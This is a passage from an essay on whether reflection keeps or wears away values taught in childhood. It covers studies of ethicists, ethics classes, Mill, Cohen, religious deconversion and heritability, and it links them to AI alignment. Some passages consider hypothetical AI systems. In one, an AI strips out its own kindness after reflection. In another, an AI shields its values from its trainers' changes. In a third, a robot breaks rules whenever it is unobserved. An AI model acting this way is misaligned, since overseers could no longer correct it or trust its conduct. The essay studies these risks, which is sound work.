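If better moral reasoning makes people more consistent, professional ethicists should be especially consistent, since they reason about right and wrong for a living. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares them with other professors on 18 measures. Some came from a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, described in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014). For others, the researchers observed behavior directly, for example by counting the cups left behind at philosophy conferences and by sending professors emails that appeared to come from students.

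| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Ate mammal meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| No contact with their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |

On 15 of the 18 measures, the differences between ethicists and the comparison groups were small enough to be due to chance. The charity results depended on the comparison group. Ethicists did worse on one measure, since ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled nearly all the measures, ethicists did the wrong thing 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%. With more than 18,000 observations, a difference of even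 two percentage points would probably have shown up.

Sixty percent of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the two groups differed by only eight percentage points in how many had eaten mammal meat for dinner, and that difference might be due to chance.

For the coherence view, how closely people's behaviour matched their own opinions matters more than how well they behaved. Across all the measures, the correlation between opinion and behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, with no reliable difference between the groups. The pattern also varied by issue. Compared with other professors, ethicists showed a higher correlation on voting (0.36 against 0.01) but a lower one on how much to give (0.33 against 0.62).

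*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) treats these findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning strongly influences moral conduct. Philipp Schönegger and a colleague have since independently repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). Again, ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which they judged more strictly and also reported doing less.

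The study can't show what reasoning does for someone who had done very little of it, because the comparison groups were also highly educated people who are used to arguing. Many academic ethicists are also trying to find correct theories rather than improve themselves. And most of the measures are small courtesies, which may be a poor guide to whether someone is gentle with her children. Still, if reflection strongly pushed people towards consistency, we would expect decades of it to have had a visible effect, and the study found none.

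### What students bought for lunch

Randomised experiments would be better evidence, but until recently there were hardly any. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) looked for direct evidence and found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations. Together they suggested no overall effect, but there was too little research for a firm conclusion.

Schwitzgebel then joined two more optimistic philosophers, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* has turned many readers into vegetarians. For a later paper, also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, they divided 1,332 students in California into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet predicted that the first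 group would buy less meat, and Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

Campus food receipts for 495 of the students showed that Schwitzgebel was wrong. Before the class, 52% of both groups' larger purchases contained meat. Afterwards, this fell to 45% for the students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% for the charity group. Opinions changed too. 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

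These figures fit together surprisingly well. If the extra 14% who disapproved of factory-farmed meat had all stopped buying meat, purchases would have fallen from 52% to about 45%. But we can't tell from the averages whether a few students gave up meat completely or many cut back a little.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the students weren't so consistent. The researchers gave them $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant that was advertising new vegan dishes. In each group, only 10% of the students who used a voucher chose a meal without meat or fish. If voucher users in the meat group had the same opinions as their classmates, at least a third of them disapproved of factory-farmed meat and bought meat or fish anyway.

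The charity article may even have backfired. Students who discussed it were less inclined than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. Singer argues that people should treat a distant stranger's life as more important than their own comforts, which is the kind of general principle the coherence view is concerned with. Some students may have decided that luxuries were acceptable once they saw what the principle would require them to give up.

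In the original experiment, vegetarians led all the discussions of meat, so the students might have been responding to their teachers more than to the arguments. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated it with teachers who had a variety of diets, and showed a film of factory farms to only half of the classes. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, though the receipts covered only 113 of the students taking the classes. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, which makes it more likely that reading and discussion contributed to the drop.

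It is less clear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues in which economics students learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to about its old level by the end of the year. But Jalil's team reported in 2023 that the students who had the lesson continued to eat less meat than the control group over three years.

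### Why judgment and conduct come apart

One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people argue their way to the conclusion that suits them. In experiments that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1997, participants had to divide a pleasant task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger. The researchers offered them a coin, and about half tossed it. Around 90% of those who did gave themselves the pleasant task, a result that a fair coin would hardly ever produce. They wanted to look fair, perhaps to themselves, without risking the dull task. Better reasoning wouldn't obviously make such people act more fairly, and it might give them better excuses.

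Someone with weakness of will reaches the right conclusion but doesn't act on it. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) cites a distinction by the psychologist Joshua Greene, much like the one between goal-directed action and habit, that suggests how this could happen. A philosophy class can change someone's beliefs about the effects of eating a burger in an afternoon, but it does much less to change the value they have learned to place on burgers by enjoying thousands of them. Similarly, someone who has been rewarded for sharing all her life could keep sharing after losing an argument about whether she ought to.

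Blasi's own explanation was moral identity, or how central being a good person is to someone's sense of self. He thought people act on a moral judgment when failing to do so would feel like betraying themselves. This would explain why children who were told they were helpful people went on to give more. But Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found a correlation of only about 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, so moral identity predicts behaviour no better than moral reasoning does. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, in *Phronesis and the Knowledge–Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education*, therefore consider whether what connects judgment to action is Aristotle's practical wisdom, which combines several abilities. That may be right, but an explanation with more parts is harder to test.

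Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. On this view, ethicists who conclude that eating meat is wrong also notice that their colleagues still do it, and they settle for being no worse. If so, people's moral standards for themselves come largely from other people, and better arguments will change those standards slowly unless they change everyone's behavior at once.

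### Whether inconsistency protects kindness

People's moral reasoning becomes more orderly with age and education, but their conduct follows it only loosely. Some alignment researchers might find this reassuring. Suppose the woman who still shares at thirty-four hears an argument that she has no reason to care about people who can't repay her, and she can't find the flaw in it. If her conduct follows her conclusions as loosely as the students' and professors' did, she will probably go on sharing.

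The same looseness also protects indifference from good arguments, and it protects her kindness only while the looseness lasts. She can care a great deal about a hurt child in front of her and very little about one abroad because she seldom has to choose one rule for both. A mind that reliably acted on its conclusions would have to choose, and we can't tell from her life so far which rule she would pick. On the whole, weak coherence seems more like a reason human kindness has gone untested than a reason to expect it to survive the test.

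The nearest thing to a test comes from studying people who have organised their lives around a few moral commitments. Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 of them for *Some Do Care* (1992), including people who had spent decades working for the poor or for civil rights. They described little conflict between what they wanted and what they thought was right. About half scored no higher than the conventional stages, 3 and 4, on Kohlberg's dilemmas, so exceptional reasoning doesn't explain that half's consistency. The interviews show that a person can be both unusually coherent and unusually kind. But Colby and Damon chose people they admired, and if they had looked for consistent people instead, they would also have found some who had organised their lives just as thoroughly around money or a cause that hurt anyone who got in its way.

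## What reflection does to values taught in childhood

James Mill, a Scottish philosopher, educated his son John Stuart at home and hoped to make him a reformer. Like the father of the girl with the grapes, he relied heavily on praise and blame. He wanted the boy to connect pleasure with whatever helped humanity and pain with whatever harmed it. John Stuart became one of the most influential moral philosophers of the nineteenth century and concluded that this kind of training has a weakness.

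In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that praise, blame and early impressions can attach a person's conscience to almost anything, even absurd or harmful things. But as her intellect develops, wholly artificial moral feelings give way to "the dissolving force of analysis". She examines the feeling, finds nothing behind it except her teachers' approval, and gradually stops feeling it. A taught feeling survives if it fits something people feel anyway. Mill thought concern for others does, because people naturally want to be in harmony with those around them, and because living among equals accustoms them to considering each other's interests.

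If Mill was right, people who reflect on the values they were taught should keep those that a natural feeling supports and drop the rest. Kindness seems to have such support, since the toddlers picked up a stranger's marker without any reward. A rule about which fork to use presumably has none, yet many reflective people still follow it, perhaps because it takes so little effort that they never examine it.

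### Mill's breakdown

Mill had seen his own moral feelings give way. In his *Autobiography*, he describes how in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted happened at once. He realised that he wouldn't be, and because he had built his life around those reforms, he felt that he had nothing left to live for.

Mill blamed his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to tie his pleasures and pains to the general good. He accepted that such ties can last a lifetime, but only if they become almost unbreakable before a person acquires the habit of analysis, and he had acquired it unusually early. He thought analysis weakens feelings that exist only because someone once paired two things in our minds, while it strengthens our grasp of causes and effects because those connections really exist. The introduction to his collected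 works, *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, describes this as a conflict within the programme of his father's friend Jeremy Bentham, which conditioned people while encouraging them to criticise everything.

About six months later, Mill wept at a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died promises to be everything to his family. He was relieved that he could still feel something. Two years after the crisis began, Wordsworth's poems persuaded him that he had nothing to fear from analysis as long as he cultivated his feelings too. He had relapses, but he went on analysing and campaigning for the rest of his life.

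Mill's case shows that a person can lose all feeling for values they were taught through praise, understand where those values came from, and later care about them again. A single case can't show how often this happens, and it is weak evidence about the cause, especially because Mill wrote his account decades later and had a theory to illustrate.

Several details also count against his diagnosis. By Mill's own account, he was already in a "dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question. He lost his ambition and vanity along with his benevolence, and he stopped enjoying music, which he had loved since childhood. If analysis dissolves only feelings created by praise and blame, his enjoyment of music should have survived. A doctor today would probably suspect depression. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* instead traces the question to his long-standing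 suspicion that he lacked feeling.

He also kept making speeches at his debating society throughout the worst winter, out of what he called force of habit. His conduct continued for a while after he lost the feelings that were supposed to motivate it.

### Soares's argument from reflection

Soares is more pessimistic than Mill. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that even if training instilled some kindness in an AI, it would probably be "shredded under reflection". Small differences in how the AI resolved conflicts among its values could greatly change what it ended up wanting.

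For example, an AI might be kind when it thinks about particular people but recommend ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. Soares remarks that real game theorists are similar. The AI might decide that its abstract reasoning was right, remove its kindness, and find another way to get people to cooperate.

In Soares's best human example, a man enjoys sneering at people on the other side of politics but feels slightly uneasy about it, and eventually the unease leads him to stop. His pleasure in sneering was much stronger than his doubt, so a value's strength evidently doesn't guarantee that it survives reflection. That change was for the better, but a faint suspicion that kindness is irrational could lead someone to abandon kindness in the same way. Soares concedes that each of his specific AI examples is implausible, but he claims that the outcome is very sensitive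 to the details and that nobody should count on a good one.

### One child in view and one out of sight

Suppose a woman would pay $1,000 to save a child drowning in front of her, but nothing to save a child in another country. She notices this and wants one rule for both cases.

| What she decides | Pays for the child in view | Pays for the child out of sight | What she has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
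| Widen her concern | $1,000 | $1,000 | A bill that could take all her savings |
| Drop her concern | $0 | $0 | Walking past a drowning child |
| Treat distance as relevant | $1,000 | $0 | That a child's claim to help depends on where the child is |

All three decisions are consistent, so a wish for consistency can't tell her which to choose.

The way she settles the conflict can matter more than how strongly she holds each view. Suppose she decides that distance is irrelevant and looks for a single amount, $x$, to pay for either child. Let $a$ be how firmly she believes that she should pay $1,000, which is what she feels about the child in view, and $b$ how firmly she believes that she owes nothing, which is what she feels about the other. She might choose the $x$ that makes the squared departures from these two views as small as possible, weighted by how firmly she holds them:

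$$a(1000 - x)^2 + bx^2$$

This is smallest when $x = 1000a/(a+b)$. Or she might use the plain departures instead:

$$a(1000 - x) + bx$$

For amounts between $0 and $1,000, this is smallest at $x = 1000$ if $a$ is larger than $b$, and at $x = 0$ if $b$ is larger.

| $a$ | $b$ | Pays per child, using squares | Pays per child, using plain departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | $510 | $1,000 |
| 49 | 51 | $490 | $0 |

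Two women with almost the same convictions would pay almost the same amount if they both minimised the squares of their departures from those convictions. If they both minimised the plain departures, one would pay in full for every child and the other would let the child in front of her drown. So Soares is right that some ways of resolving a conflict are extremely sensitive to small differences, but others aren't. Nobody reflects by minimising a formula, and we don't know which method human reflection resembles more.

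In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested something close to this. They gave people $5 for filling in a survey and then asked for donations to Save the Children. People who read about one hungry seven-year-old girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.17. Participants who first learned that people tend to give more to a single identified victim were more consistent, but almost entirely because they gave less for the girl. They gave $1.36 on average for her and $1.26 after reading the statistics.

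That result would worry anyone who hopes that reflection widens kindness, but it is weak evidence. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about a thousand people, they found no sign that the girl attracted more money in the first place, or that the lesson made any difference.

### Which values do the reflecting

Shard theorists argue that people judge changes to their values by the values they already have, whether the change would come from reflection or from a pill. If the woman's reasoning implied that she should leave the child in the water, her concern for the child would be one of her reasons for rejecting that reasoning.

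Turner works this out for an imaginary AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The AI's trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, which stand in for whatever people might want an AI to value. It comes to care about diamonds while it is still fairly stupid, and later understands its own training well enough to protect this value from change.

The AI's values still conflict at times. For instance, it likes looking at diamonds, so it might stop to admire one nearby and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred others. If it collected the hundred first, it could come back to look at the nearby one. A joint policy serves both values better, and Turner calls the agreement between them a "values handshake". The AI becomes consistent by adopting such a policy, which partly satisfies every value strong enough to influence it.

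Shard theorists can also explain why the man stopped sneering. His pleasure in it conflicted directly with other things he cared about, probably including kindness, and those had more influence when he thought about what sort of person to be. The result was fairly predictable, and it gives no reason to expect reflection to weaken kindness too.

However, reflection protects only the values that take part in it. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* lists as an open question how to connect the AI's concern for diamonds to its picture of itself, so that its other values don't remove that concern. People have many desires that play no part in their reflection. A woman who wants ice cream whenever she sees it doesn't think that eating it is morally important. When she plans her week, she treats the craving as a fact about herself and perhaps walks home by another street to avoid seeing ice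 cream.

Kindness could be like the craving if it amounts to a pang at the sight of an unhappy face. A person's ambition or love of a tidy argument might then guide her reflection, and she might learn to avoid unhappy faces. If she wants to be considerate and would be ashamed not to be, her kindness also influences the outcome. Most people seem to want to be kind, even if they came to endorse kindness mainly because others approve of it. The shard theorists' reply is therefore fairly convincing for ordinary adults, but less so for a mind whose kindness consists only of trained reactions.

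### Knowing where a conviction came from

A person can also be unsettled to learn that she has her values only because of how she grew up, even if she finds no conflict among them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen came from a communist family in a working-class Jewish part of Montreal, and he was still a committed egalitarian decades later. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he wonders how he can keep this view when he knows a childhood in a richer part of the city might have given him a different one. He imagines identical twins separated at birth, one raised to be a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and has answers to them. Then each realises that she would almost certainly have had her sister's beliefs if they had swapped homes.

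Cohen turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival to it if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people can see that their upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold their belief rather than a rival one.

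It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational, but hardly anyone thinks so or gives them up. Cohen doesn't claim that this applies to every taught belief. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round can point to overwhelming evidence for it, even though she might have believed it was flat if her parents had taught her that.

The puzzle also arises outside religion and politics. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most at Harvard rejected it. He had chosen Oxford because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts, which is no reason to think the distinction sound. He considered the reply that a community knows the deepest case for its own beliefs, but saw that the other community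 presumably has an equally deep case for its own.

Cohen wasn't sure that his argument worked, and several philosophers think it doesn't. Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that it is fallacious. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses three other replies. Ronald Dworkin thought that if your reasons are good, you can count yourself lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova objects that this would also let you ignore the news that someone had hypnotised you into your belief. Another reply is that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. She answers that you might still have broken your own standards in reaching yours. Roger White argued that the real worry is that other intelligent people disagree with you. But if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, you would still have good reason to doubt your beliefs even though nobody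 disagreed.

Vavova proposes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on your arguments for it. She imagines an experiment on pet therapy in which researchers secretly prime half the participants to misread the data. If you took part and came away convinced, you should lose confidence, because there is a 50% chance that you were primed. The mere possibility that someone primed you, without any evidence of it, is no reason to change your mind. Vavova thinks Cohen probably had reason to worry, because he considered the two universities equally good, yet students' beliefs depended on which one they attended.

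By this test, the woman who still shares at thirty-four needn't be very alarmed to learn why her father praised her, because most parents, including those with nothing to gain from her, want children to be kind to the people around them. If he had taught her instead that daughters owe their fathers half their salaries, his motives would be good evidence that the lesson was wrong. She would have more trouble deciding how much she owes strangers, because people with different upbringings disagree about it and none of them obviously has better grounds. So Cohen's puzzle gives her more reason to doubt how far her kindness should extend than whether she should be kind to the people around her.

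Learning where a value came from threatens beliefs more than feelings, as Cohen's lecture acknowledges. If a woman learned that her father's stories had given her a love of the sea, she would have no reason to stop loving it. Similarly, she could lose confidence in her belief that everyone ought to be kind and still want her friends to be happy. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that someone who decides her conscience is only a feeling might try to ignore it, but that people who believe morality exists outside their minds ignore theirs just as easily.

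### How many people leave their childhood religion

Religion is a much larger test than any one philosopher's life. Parents teach it early, with plenty of praise and correction, and many children later decide whether to keep it.

Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, used two large Pew Research Center surveys and found that 35% of American adults had left their childhood religion, while 56% still identified with it. Most of the rest had never had a religion. Among adults raised in a religion, about two thirds had kept it and nearly a quarter now had none. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, finds no clear evidence that any generation Pew can follow over time has recently become more religious.

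So a large minority of people can lose a value despite years of teaching, but it is less clear that reflection is the cause. Among people who had left their childhood religion, who could give several reasons, 46% said that no longer believing its teachings was a very important one. But 38% said the same of gradually drifting away, and 38% of the religion not being important in their lives. Drifting away is closer to gradual forgetting than to rejecting a belief after reflection.

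The timing is also ambiguous. According to Alper and colleagues, 85% of those who had switched did so by age 30, and 46% as children or teenagers. People's ability to reason grows a lot in those years, but they also leave home and make new friends. Among people raised in a religion, 74% of those aged 65 and over still had it, compared with 55% of those under 30. If time spent reflecting were the main cause of leaving, more of the older group should have left, because they have had longer to think. The generation someone was born into evidently matters a great deal.

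The strength of the early training seems to matter as well.

| How religious the childhood home was | Still have their childhood religion |
|---|---|
| High | 82% |
| Medium-high | 77% |
| Medium-low | 62% |
| Low | 47% |

This fits Mill's view that taught associations last if they are strong enough before analysis begins. But very religious parents probably also keep pressuring their adult children. Memories of childhood may be unreliable too, since someone who has left a church may remember it as worse than it was.

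### What remains after belief goes

People who leave a religion don't usually intend to stop being good. Among Americans with no religion, 78% said an important reason for having none was that they could be moral without it. If their kindness depended on believing that God commands it, it should fade when they lose that belief.

In *Religious Residue* (2021), Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues compared religious, formerly religious and never religious people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. They found that some of the psychology and behaviour of religious people persisted in those who had left, which they called religious residue. For example, people who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, offers another explanation. Many non-religious people volunteer too, and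 being a volunteer may be an important part of a person's identity, whatever they believe. Either way, people tended to keep volunteering after losing the beliefs that may have been their original reason for it.

Moral attitudes show a similar pattern. The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, written by some of the researchers, reports that religious people endorsed moral values such as care, loyalty and respect for authority most strongly, followed by people who had left religion and then people who had never been religious. The exception was fairness, which those who had left valued about as much as those who had stayed. The middle position of those who left suggests that they kept some of their commitment to these values and lost some. But people who later leave may have been less committed from the start, and a comparison at one moment can't rule that out.

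Following the same people over time gives better evidence. The sociologist Philip Schwadel and his colleagues used four rounds of a national study of young Americans. Gayman (2021) reports in *'Residue effect'* that participants who had left religion still held values very similar to those of participants who had stayed. How long the similarity lasts is unclear, and some of the data suggest that it fades.

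*Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) found the opposite pattern for political views, using eight samples with 11,017 people in total. People who had left religion were more liberal than those who had stayed, and in the pooled samples they were even more liberal than people who had never been religious. So some of what a religion teaches survives after people leave it, while some turns into nearly the opposite. If Mill was right, the surviving part should be whatever matches feelings that people have anyway. Care and fairness seem likely candidates, but respect for authority also lasted to some extent, and the reason for that is less obvious.

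### Values over a lifetime

Few studies follow people's values from youth to old age. The most famous began in the 1930s at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. Most students came from well-off conservative families, while most of their teachers were liberal. Before the 1936 presidential election, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, but only about 15% of third- and fourth-year students did. He and his colleagues traced many of the women about 25 years later and again in 1984, and most had remained fairly liberal.

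A few years among new people at college were enough to replace the views these women had learned from their families, and the new views lasted for half a century. The arguments they heard there may have persuaded them, but they may also have been following the popular students, who tended to be liberal. Newcomb thought many stayed liberal because they chose friends and husbands who agreed with them. Here too, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from reflection and how much came from the people around them.

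Personality traits also become more stable with age. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that measured the same people more than once, usually several years apart. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores was about 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.74 after the age of 50. If scores follow bell curves, someone in the upper half for a trait had about a 60% chance of staying there in childhood, 68% in the college years and 77% after 50.

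These figures rise as people have more time to reflect, whereas we would expect them to fall if ordinary adult reflection regularly changed people's characters drastically. But traits such as sociability aren't moral values. Most adults may also do very little of the reflecting that worries Soares, and the figures would look much the same if nobody ever examined their values.

### Whether economics makes students selfish

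Economics students spend years with the kind of reasoning Soares had in mind when he mentioned game theorists. They learn, for example, that a purely selfish player should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, whatever the other player does. If such abstract reasoning tends to displace kindness, they should become less kind as they learn it.

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published evidence that studying economics can make people less cooperative. When students at Cornell played a prisoner's dilemma for money, economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%. Less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics, so the researchers also questioned students at the beginning and end of a term, asking, for instance, whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100. They compared an astronomy class with two economics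 classes, one taught by a specialist in game theory and the other by a specialist in development in Maoist China. The game theorist's students were the most likely to give less honest answers at the end of the term than at the beginning.

But students may not treat a real envelope the way they say they would treat an imaginary one. Anthony Yezer and colleagues left real envelopes, each containing $10 and an address, in university classrooms in 1996. Students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. Each group had only 32 envelopes, so this doesn't prove that economics students are more honest, but it is not what the Cornell results would lead us to expect.

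Better evidence came from the University of Zurich, where students decide every term whether to give to two funds for students in need. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier reported in 2003 that the economics students who gave less already did so when they arrived, and that studying economics didn't reduce their giving. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found something similar among economics majors in Washington state, although students from other subjects did give less after taking an economics course. More recently, Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after four different microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on how selfish they were.

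Economics seems to attract somewhat less generous people more than it makes people less generous. That counts against the idea that understanding the case for selfishness is enough to make someone selfish. The test is weak, though, because these courses teach students to predict what selfish people would do and seldom ask them to become selfish. Hardly any student tries to rebuild her character to fit the theory, or would know how to, whereas an AI that could edit its own values might change them to fit it.

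## What else keeps human kindness in place

A woman who is still kind at thirty-four is evidence for lasting training only if the training is what keeps her kind. Much of her kindness may be due to her genes, her friends' good opinion of her, or the fact that the people around her could punish her for treating them badly.

### Genes and the shared home

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled the results of twin studies. Heritability was about 48% for emotional empathy (sharing what other people feel) and about 27% for cognitive empathy (understanding what they feel). According to *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, several studies have found that genes account for about half of the differences between adults in altruism, empathy and social responsibility. Most of the rest comes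 from experiences that siblings don't share, such as an illness or a chance friendship.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents rated how prosocial their twins were. The ratings correlated at 0.37 for identical twins and 0.08 for fraternal ones. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.58, which leaves an impossible share of −0.21 (0.37 − 0.58) for the shared home. The researchers' fuller model, which doesn't allow negative shares, gives 0.45 for genes and zero for the shared home. The negative share may be due to chance, or parents may have exaggerated the differences between fraternal twins, which would inflate the genetic share. When the researchers used an experimental task instead of parents' ratings, they found no significant effect of either genes or the shared home.

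Studies based directly on DNA also give lower figures. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* covered 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe and found that genetic variants accounted for only 11% of the differences in their empathy scores. This method mostly misses rare variants, so the true figure is probably higher, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that twin studies overstate the role of genes.

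At least one part of empathy, recognising emotions, may come mainly from the home. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins could recognise emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike in this ability than fraternal twins. Perhaps the girl with the grapes had to learn at home to notice that a playmate looked left out, even if she partly inherited her tendency to care.

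The effect of the shared home also seems to shrink as children grow. *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008) describes how 409 pairs of twins reacted when their mothers or the researchers pretended to be in pain. Between 14 and 36 months, genetic effects grew and those of the shared home declined. In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin found the same pattern in parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour. Laura Koenig and colleagues had found it for religiousness in 2005.

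| Trait | Age | Genes | Shared home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | 2 | 32% | 47% |
| Prosocial behaviour | 7 | 61% | 3% |
| Religiousness | Adolescence | 12% | 56% |
| Religiousness | Adulthood | 44% | 18% |

Some of the home's apparent early effect may come from how it was measured, since one parent rates both two-year-olds and may be generous or strict with both. The figures on religiousness in adolescence rely on adults' memories. But in 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported a similar pattern for political attitudes. The shared home mattered a lot throughout adolescence, and genetic influence appeared only in early adulthood, among people who had left their parents' home. Parents' influence on political attitudes, at least, seems to depend partly on their children still living with them.

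### Miller's objection to shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence of this kind against shard theory. He read shard theory as close to a blank-slate theory, in which genes supply a few crude rewards and experience builds everything else. He argued that if such a theory were true, genes would matter most at birth and less as experience accumulates, but the heritability of many traits rises with age. He put the heritability of political values at about 40% and cited studies that found genetic influences on moral and religious values. He also cited a 2015 review of almost 18,000 human traits, in which average heritability was 49%, and wrote that the shared family environment typically had negligible effects.

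That last claim needs correcting, because *Missing compared to what?* reports that shared surroundings contributed 17% on average in the same review. This is small but not negligible, though an average over so many traits, including physical ones, is weak evidence about kindness.

Shard theorists replied that they had never claimed genes stop mattering at birth. Genes can make the brain's reward circuitry differ between people, and that circuitry shapes learning throughout life. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selecting the friendliest animals in each generation, which presumably worked because foxes differ genetically in what they find rewarding. Rising heritability also fits this view. A girl who finds other people's pleasure unusually rewarding has little chance to act on that at two, but by twenty she has had years to choose friends and pastimes that suit her. Nobody supposes there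 is a gene for liking a particular river or neighbour, so most specific likings must be learned, even if the rewards behind them are inherited.

This answers Miller's charge that heritable values contradict the theory. But it leaves shard theory with no definite prediction about heritability, so twin studies can hardly test it. Miller's evidence is a bigger problem for the usual argument from human development, since the same genes could make a person kind at both four and thirty-four.

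The mentoring trial in Germany escapes this problem, because the researchers offered mentors at random. It may seem strange that a year of weekly visits could make a lasting difference when growing up in the same home appears to make so little. But the two results measure different things. If half of a population has an experience that raises kindness by $d$ standard deviations and half doesn't, the experience adds about $d^2/4$ to the variance. For the trial's effect of 0.27, that is

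$$\frac{0.27^2}{4} \approx 0.018,$$

or less than 2% of the differences between children. A twin study with a few hundred pairs would have no hope of detecting it. So upbringing can do some lasting good and still explain very little about why some adults are kinder than others.

### Reward that never stops

Under the simple learning rule, the effect of a father's praise should fade after he stops giving it. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that human brains produce what he calls approval reward, so the reward might never stop.

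While the girl and her father are paying attention to each other, his pleasure is rewarding to her in itself, and his displeasure is unpleasant. She doesn't have to learn this, any more than she has to learn to like sugar.

It is harder to explain how her father's approval can reward the girl when he is absent. Byrnes does this in *Social drives 1* (2025) using the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector that makes the sight of a big spider unpleasant, but they can't build one for the knowledge that a spider is behind you. If only the sight set off the unpleasant signal, people would learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain generalises before it issues the signal, so believing the spider is there is enough to set off the same signal. In the same way, the girl can get a real reward from imagining that her father, or anyone else she admires, is pleased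 with her.

Suppose that praise is worth 1 to her and imagined approval is worth 0.3. The learning rule now predicts that when the praise stops, her expectation of reward will fall towards 0.3 instead of zero, and stay there for as long as she keeps imagining approval. Unlike a playmate's smile, imagined approval could also explain why she gives an honest valuation of her aunt's furniture when nobody will check, since she can picture what her aunt would have thought.

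Approval reward can also make a person proud of being kind, because it depends on what the person is thinking. If the girl shares her grapes while scheming to look generous, she can imagine how little her friends would admire the scheme. Wanting to be generous brings a better reward, and so does thinking of herself as a generous person. After years of this, she wants to be kind and is proud of wanting it. By contrast, if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed his robot following a rule, Byrnes expects that the robot would come to want him to notice it following rules, and would break them whenever he wasn't looking.

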